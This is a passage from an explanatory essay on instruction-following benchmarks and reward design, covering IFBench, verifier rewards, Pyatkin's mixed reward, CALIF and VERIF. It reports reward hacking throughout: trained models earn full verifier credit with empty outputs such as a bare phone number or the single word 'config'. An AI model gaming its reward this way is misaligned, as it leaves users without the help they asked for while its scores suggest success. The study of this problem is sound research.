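The categories also shifted. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) praised GPT-5 for accuracy, such as finding specialist knowledge. The first version of the paper gave "carefully following instructions" as an example of accuracy, but the revised version praised GPT-5 for instruction following instead. Whether Claude and GPT-5 appear to have failed for different reasons therefore depends partly on how the experts' comments were sorted. The difference in broken formatting is the most consistent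 finding.

The table also leaves at least 70% of each model's losses unexplained. Claude's work lost 52.4% of its comparisons, but the reasons listed for those losses account for only 14.8% of comparisons. For GPT-5, the figures are 61.2% and 18.1%. A missing file is easy to name and classify, while an expert who found the professional's work better may have given a vaguer reason. If so, the table understates how often models lost on quality.

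A second review of GPT-5's losses fits this explanation. Other experts rated the rejected work and most often judged it acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They rated it bad or catastrophic about 29% of the time and better than the professional's work 23% of the time.

The labels also don't show how often a fault occurred. Experts' comments about broken formatting account for 5.1% of GPT-5's comparisons, yet over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. Patwardhan and colleagues then prompted GPT-5 to convert its files to images and inspect them. The black squares disappeared, the PowerPoint figure fell to 64% and the win rate rose by 5 points. This is better evidence than the labels that formatting errors lowered GPT-5's win rate, but better compliance may account for some of the gain, because the prompt also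 included an instruction to check the work against the user's instructions.

By the time of a 2026 conference poster on *GDPval*, the best model won or tied about 74% of its comparisons. The poster still calls instruction following the main failure, but it discusses only the Claude, GPT-5, Gemini and Grok models by name, and its account of them closely follows the first version of the paper. It doesn't explain why experts rejected the new leading model's work in the other 26% of comparisons.

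## Training models on compliance alone

Researchers can test how pursuing a compliance score affects quality by training one model to score higher on compliance and comparing its answers before and after. This is a more direct test than comparing released models, which differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect. If quality falls after training, the score leaves out something that matters, and the new answers show what it is.

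### A program as the reward

A programmatic verifier makes this kind of training inexpensive. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and the verifier checks each one against the constraints and assigns it a reward. The usual algorithm, GRPO, compares each reward with the average for that prompt, then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely. Training repeats this process over tens of thousands of prompts.

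The program can't distinguish between answers that meet the same constraints. A reply consisting only of "555-0142" meets all three of the landlord's explicit constraints, so it earns the same reward as an excellent letter. The short reply is also safer, because every extra sentence could break a constraint. Training may therefore push the model towards such answers. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. *IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets. A program that looks only for the brackets will accept the word "title" between them.

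### Better compliance, worse answers

Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, in this way. They first needed a test whose constraints weren't used in training, because many models had become good at IFEval's constraints without getting much better at others. Their benchmark, IFBench, has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint, all of which programs can check. Most of the requests come from real chatbot logs, and people checked that each was compatible with its one or two constraints. The constraints include ordinary ones, such as keeping the word count within a range, and odd ones, such as ending every sentence with an emoji or writing two statements for every question. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50% on IFBench in 2025.

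Pyatkin and colleagues trained on IFEval's constraints and 29 new types that don't appear in IFBench. They tested general quality with AlpacaEval 2, in which an LLM judge compares the model's and a reference model's answers to ordinary chat prompts. The score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins.

| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
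| Trained on the verifier's reward | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Trained on a mixed reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Training with the verifier's reward greatly improved compliance, even with types of constraint that weren't in the training data. The model's score on IFBench constraints about individual words, such as a limit on repetition, rose from 7.0 to 48.1. But its AlpacaEval score fell by more than a third. Pyatkin's team describe the losses on other benchmarks as slight, which is fair for mathematics (84.3 to 83.2 on GSM8K) and general knowledge (68.7 to 66.4 on MMLU) but not for AlpacaEval. Chance is unlikely to explain that drop, since *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on another family of open models, found that AlpacaEval scores typically vary by a little over a point between repeated runs.

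### Putting quality back into the reward

The last row of the table comes from a reward that also depends on quality. A *reward model*, which is a model trained to predict which answers people prefer, gives each answer a score *S*. If *V* is the verifier's reward, the final reward *F* is

> F = V + 1, if V > 0 and S > 7
>
> F = V − 0.5, if V > 0 and S ≤ 7
>
> F = V, if V ≤ 0

The threshold of 7 is about the average score that this reward model gives. An answer that meets no constraints can't earn the bonus, however good it is.

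If each of the landlord's three explicit constraints is worth 1 point, the verifier's reward is 3 for the bare phone number and 2 for the well-written first letter, which leaves the number out. The mixed reward is 2.5 for the bare number and 3 for the letter, assuming the reward model scores the letter above 7 and the bare number below. Crossing that threshold is worth 1.5 points, as much as one and a half constraints. A good letter that also gives the number would get 4.

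The mixed reward avoided most of the loss on AlpacaEval, but IFBench rose by only 4.5 points instead of 19.1. Some of the difference may come from training length, since the mixed-reward result is from step 1,100 and Pyatkin's runs typically lasted about 2,000 steps.

Guo and colleagues make quality a condition instead of a bonus. An LLM judge works out what the user was trying to get and decides whether the answer delivers it. The answer earns 1 if it passes this check and meets every constraint, and 0 otherwise, so a bare phone number would earn nothing. To look for reward hacking, they used separate trap prompts that invite shortcuts, such as copying a placeholder instead of filling it in. They kept these prompts out of training so that the model couldn't learn to avoid the traps. The check reduced the share of shortcut answers from 14.53% to 7.60%. With the whole method, Qwen2.5-32B's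 IFEval score rose from 79.48 to 87.43 and its average over 12 general tests stayed at about 75.3. (A reward based on LIFT-Bench's checklist would cover the task's content too.)

Other developers accept the loss and repair it later. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that training on compliance can lower scores on ArenaHard, a test of human preference. Its developers therefore train on compliance first, without a reward model, and then on preferences. They found that the preference training hardly affects compliance.

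### High compliance and low quality in released models

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in models already in use. They measured compliance with an all-or-nothing score on IFBench. To measure quality, they had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rate from 1 to 10 how well each answer dealt with the request, then averaged the three ratings.

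Among frontier models, those with higher compliance tended to have lower quality. All of them scored well for quality on the request alone, but adding the constraint lowered their scores, and the most compliant models lost the most. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a full explanation when the prompt had no constraint, and the judges rated it 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, its entire answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4". This counts as a success on IFBench, but the judges rated it 2.00.

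This matters for rankings because Artificial Analysis, a widely used evaluation company, measures instruction following with IFBench's compliance score alone. The program-checked part of ComplexIF probably has the same limitation, since it uses the same kinds of constraint as IFBench and ranks seven open-weight models in a similar order.

Frontier models differ in many ways besides how they were trained to follow instructions, so Yoon and colleagues made a closer comparison using OLMo 3, whose developers release saved versions from several stages of training. They compared three pairs of versions, each made up of a model trained on preferences with a method called DPO and the same model after further training with reinforcement learning. In all three pairs, the later version complied with instructions more but gave worse answers.

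However, the verifier was only one source of reward. *Olmo 3* lists about 105,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning of its "Think" models, which reason before answering, and only 29% are about constraints. The rest are about mathematics, programming and general chat, and an LLM judge rewards quality on the chat prompts. The report also gives AlpacaEval scores, which show a less uniform decline:

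| OLMo model | IFBench before | IFBench after | AlpacaEval 2 before | AlpacaEval 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Think | 28.3 | 41.6 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| 32B Think, 750 steps | 34.4 | 47.6 | 78.6 | 74.2 |
| 32B Think, 2,300 steps | 34.4 | 68.1 | 78.6 | 69.1 |
| 7B Instruct | 29.3 | 32.3 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| 32B Instruct | 36.3 | 39.7 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

The 32B Think model fits Yoon's account well, because longer training further raised its compliance and lowered its AlpacaEval score. The 32B Instruct model fits less well, because it lost almost 10 points on AlpacaEval while gaining only 3.4 on IFBench. Something else in the training mixture may have caused the drop. The same training raised its score on a mathematics contest, AIME 2024, from 35.2 to 67.8.

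A separate experiment in *Olmo 3* isolates the effect better. When the developers trained a 7B model only on IFEval-style prompts, its IFEval score rose but its AlpacaEval score fell. Training on the full mixture produced a similar IFEval score without the drop in AlpacaEval. The developers attribute this to the judge's reward for chat.

### The same models under two rewards

Yoon's team then ran their own training, with everything but the reward held constant. They started from five settings: Tülu 3 8B and two small Qwen3 models, each of the latter with and without reasoning before the answer. The training data had 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each, and the verifier's reward was the share of constraints met. GPT-5.6 Sol alone rated quality this time. The averages over the five settings include their remedy, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following):

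| | Compliance (0–100) | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Verifier's reward | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

Training on the verifier's reward lowered quality in all five settings. Compliance rose most and quality fell most on constraints about individual words. Answers to those prompts also became much shorter. For one prompt, the model had to define preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads in a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. Before training, a model defined all four but did not use the symbol. After training, it put the symbol before each of the four names and defined none of them. The program passed this answer, but the judge gave it 1 out of 10.

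### How CALIF works

Yoon and colleagues start from Bayes' rule. If *x* is the request, *c* the constraints and *y* an answer, then the best answer to the whole prompt maximises

> log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

The left-hand term is high if the answer meets the constraints, which the verifier checks. The right-hand term is high if the answer is a likely response to the request alone, which the verifier's reward doesn't measure. For "555-0142", the left-hand term is very high, but the right-hand term is very low because people who ask for a letter almost never get a phone number in reply.

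A language model can estimate the missing term because it assigns a probability to every token of a text. CALIF uses the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, which the original model calculates given only the request. This average is negative, and values closer to zero mean the answer is more predictable.

Rewarding predictability directly fails. When Yoon's team trained Qwen3-1.7B this way, the model learned to repeat itself, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. Its average answer grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, and its quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

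CALIF therefore rewards answers only for falling within a range. Before training starts, the original model answers every prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without. The predictability of these two answers, both judged against the request alone, sets the limits for that prompt. The constrained answer usually gives the lower limit, because constraints tend to force unusual wording. If *V* is the share of constraints met, a new answer earns:

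| Predictability of the new answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below the lower limit | V |
| Between the limits | V + 0.1, provided V is above 0 |
| Above the upper limit | 0 |

An answer below the range may be neglecting the request, so it gets no bonus. An answer above it is more predictable than the model's natural reply, which may be a sign of repetition, so it gets nothing at all. (If the constrained answer happens to be the more predictable one, no range exists. CALIF then gives no bonus and keeps only the rule against answers above the upper limit.)

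Suppose the limits for the landlord's prompt are −1.5 and −0.9. A letter that meets all three explicit constraints and scores −1.2 gets a reward of 1.1. The bare phone number, which scores perhaps −6, gets 1. A letter that repeats one sentence until it reaches 150 words might score −0.4 and get 0. The landlord's first letter meets two of the three constraints, so its reward is at most 0.77, less than the bare number's. Pyatkin's mixed reward would rank the first letter above the bare number. CALIF's bonus works more like a tie-break between answers that meet the same number of constraints.

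This small bonus is enough, perhaps because GRPO compares answers to the same prompt with one another. If they all meet the constraints, only the bonus separates them. On Qwen3-1.7B, Yoon and colleagues tried bonuses from 0.001 to 1, and each one improved compliance without lowering quality.

### What each part of the reward does

Removing parts of CALIF shows that both limits matter. These results are also for Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning:

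| Reward | Compliance | Quality | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Verifier only | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.00 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |

Without the lower limit, the model produces short, empty answers, as it does when trained with the verifier alone. Without the upper limit, its answers become longer and somewhat worse. The exact position of the limits matters less. When Yoon's team estimated them from eight answers of each kind and made the range slightly narrower or wider, compliance stayed between 28.67 and 30.67 and quality stayed at about 4.

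A simpler, existing way to stop a model from drifting is to penalise it for moving away from the original model. In training with the verifier's reward, a strong enough penalty kept quality at 3.98, but compliance rose only from 22.22 to 23.00. CALIF raised compliance by 6.56 points at about the same quality.

Yoon and colleagues also compared CALIF with rewards that include an LLM judge's rating, much as Pyatkin's mixed reward includes a reward model's score. Tülu 3 8B scored 5.43 on quality and 26.89 on compliance when trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge, compared with 5.23 and 29.78 when trained with CALIF. The judge used the same instructions as the final evaluation, which gave its reward an advantage on quality. CALIF needs no extra model and takes much less compute to run. Pyatkin's mixed reward raised the same starting model to about 30 on IFBench, so the two methods improve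 compliance by similar amounts.

CALIF is limited because a likely answer may be false. One of the paper's sample answers, about objects moving near the speed of light, wrongly attributes the slowing of time to the formula for adding velocities. The answer is still fluent and on topic, and the judge gave it 7 out of 10.

### A judge that doesn't see the constraint

One weakness of the quality ratings on IFBench is that the judge sees the request and the answer but not the constraint. If a constraint requires every third word to be French, a model that obeys will look worse than one that doesn't, even if it answers as well as anyone could under that rule.

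The changes a constraint requires can lower an answer's quality, and this alone could make the most compliant models look the worst. Suppose an answer gets 9 for quality if it ignores the constraint and 6 if it obeys. A model that obeys 80% of the time would average 6.6, and one that obeys 40% of the time would average 7.8, though neither neglected the request. The pattern among frontier models is therefore weak evidence of neglect. The DeepSeek example is better evidence, because a requirement for exactly five numbers doesn't prevent a model from including an explanation.

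Two of IFBench's 58 constraint types forbid an answer. One requires the model to output a given sentence and "ignore all other requests", and the other requires it to repeat the request without answering it. A response that follows either one perfectly deserves the lowest quality rating. If the prompts are spread evenly over the types, these two make up about 3% of the benchmark. A fall from 4.5 to 1 on all of them would lower average quality by about 0.12 points, far less than the 1.55-point drop from verifier training.

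The judge's instructions are also confusing because they tell it to consider whether the response "meets the specified constraints" and how well it conforms to them, but the added constraints are missing. The judge may guess what they were, or mark an answer down for oddities it can't explain. The wording is the same for every model, so it doesn't directly favour any of them, but it could increase the penalty for obeying a hidden constraint.

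Yoon's before-and-after results are a better test because they include prompts where the answers met the constraints both before and after verifier training. On those prompts, quality still fell by 1.26 points on average. The judge couldn't see the constraint in either case, so any penalty for obeying should apply to both answers about equally. One of these prompts was a request to explain what a piece of code does without using any word more than five times. The original model's answer was a short paragraph that met the constraint and scored 7 for quality. After verifier training, the whole answer was "config", which also met the constraint but scored 1.

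Quality fell by 2.05 points on answers that went from failing to passing. Overall compliance rose by about 18 percentage points, so at least 18% of answers must have changed this way. If the share was close to that minimum, these answers account for about 0.18 × 2.05, or 0.37 points, of the total 1.55-point fall in quality. (They account for more if many other answers went from passing to failing.) Most of the decline therefore probably came from prompts on which the model complied no better than before, which a quality penalty for complying can't easily explain.

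Under CALIF, quality fell by only 0.28 points on answers that went from failing to passing. The other 1.77 points lost under verifier training may not have been avoidable, because the two methods fixed different prompts, and verifier training fixed more of the hard ones. CALIF may also benefit from the way Yoon's team measured quality, because CALIF's reward is higher for answers that are likely given the request alone, and the judge also rates answers against the request alone.

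The training data could also be partly responsible. Three of Pyatkin's 29 new training constraints require the model to copy the prompt instead of answering it, so training sometimes rewarded models for ignoring requests. But CALIF used the same data and kept quality up, so the data can't be the whole explanation.

In Pyatkin's AlpacaEval test, the judge sees the same prompt as the model, so no constraint is hidden from the judge. The result is therefore the clearest sign that verifier training made the model's ordinary answers worse.

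### Constraints that no program checked

Yoon and colleagues also tested the models on FollowBench and two other benchmarks in which judges mark answers against written criteria. AdvancedIF uses criteria written by experts, and ComplexBench combines constraints in complicated ways, for example by making some apply only in certain cases. The criteria include the constraints, so judges don't mark an answer down for obeying them.

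The nine measures from the three benchmarks give 45 comparisons with the starting model across the five settings. Verifier training scored better in only 14 of them, while CALIF scored better in 40. The table also includes ComplexBench's "utility" scores, which cover usefulness and factual accuracy and come closest to measuring quality.

| Setting | Measures improved by verifier training (of 9) | Utility before | Utility after verifier training | Utility after CALIF |
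|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 51.1 | 40.9 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning | 3 | 54.9 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | 60.3 | 52.6 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 6 | 63.3 | 62.6 | 63.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 2 | 58.9 | 50.0 | 58.6 |

The 45 comparisons aren't independent. FollowBench's three measures, for example, summarise the same verdicts in different ways. A few of the differences are also tiny, and the repeated runs repeat only the evaluation, so they don't show how much a second training run would differ. The pattern is more convincing than the count, because ComplexBench's measures of word use, meaning and utility fell in all five settings, while its measure of format and length, which most resembles the training constraints, rose in four.

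Verifier training therefore made the models worse at following many constraints as well as at fulfilling the request. A high score on constraints that a program can check does not reliably predict whether a model will get the tone right or cover the required content. CALIF mostly kept utility from falling without raising it, and three of its five losses were on utility.

The harm was smallest for Qwen3-4B with reasoning, where verifier training improved six of the nine measures and lowered utility by less than a point. The harm may be smaller for more capable models, but five settings, all using models with at most 8 billion parameters, aren't enough to establish this.

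A reward based on constraints doesn't have to lower quality if it covers more than a program can check. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used programs to check length, format and keywords and an LLM judge to check style and content, then averaged the two verdicts. Training an earlier version of Tülu 3 8B on this reward raised its IFEval score from 68.4 to 84.5 and its AlpacaEval 2 score from 7.9 to 22.0. That version hadn't yet been trained on preferences, so it had far more room to improve than Pyatkin's. For a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, IFEval rose from 59.9 to 75.6 while AlpacaEval fell from 16.6 to 15.5, a drop that may be due to chance.

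When Peng and colleagues removed the LLM judge and kept only the programs, the Tülu model scored 74.7 on IFEval. On CFBench, which covers a wide range of constraints, it scored 59, compared with 72 for the full method and 63 before any of this training. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the programs, because about 78% of the constraints in the training data could be checked only by the judge, so most of the instructions the programs-only model trained on had no effect on its reward.
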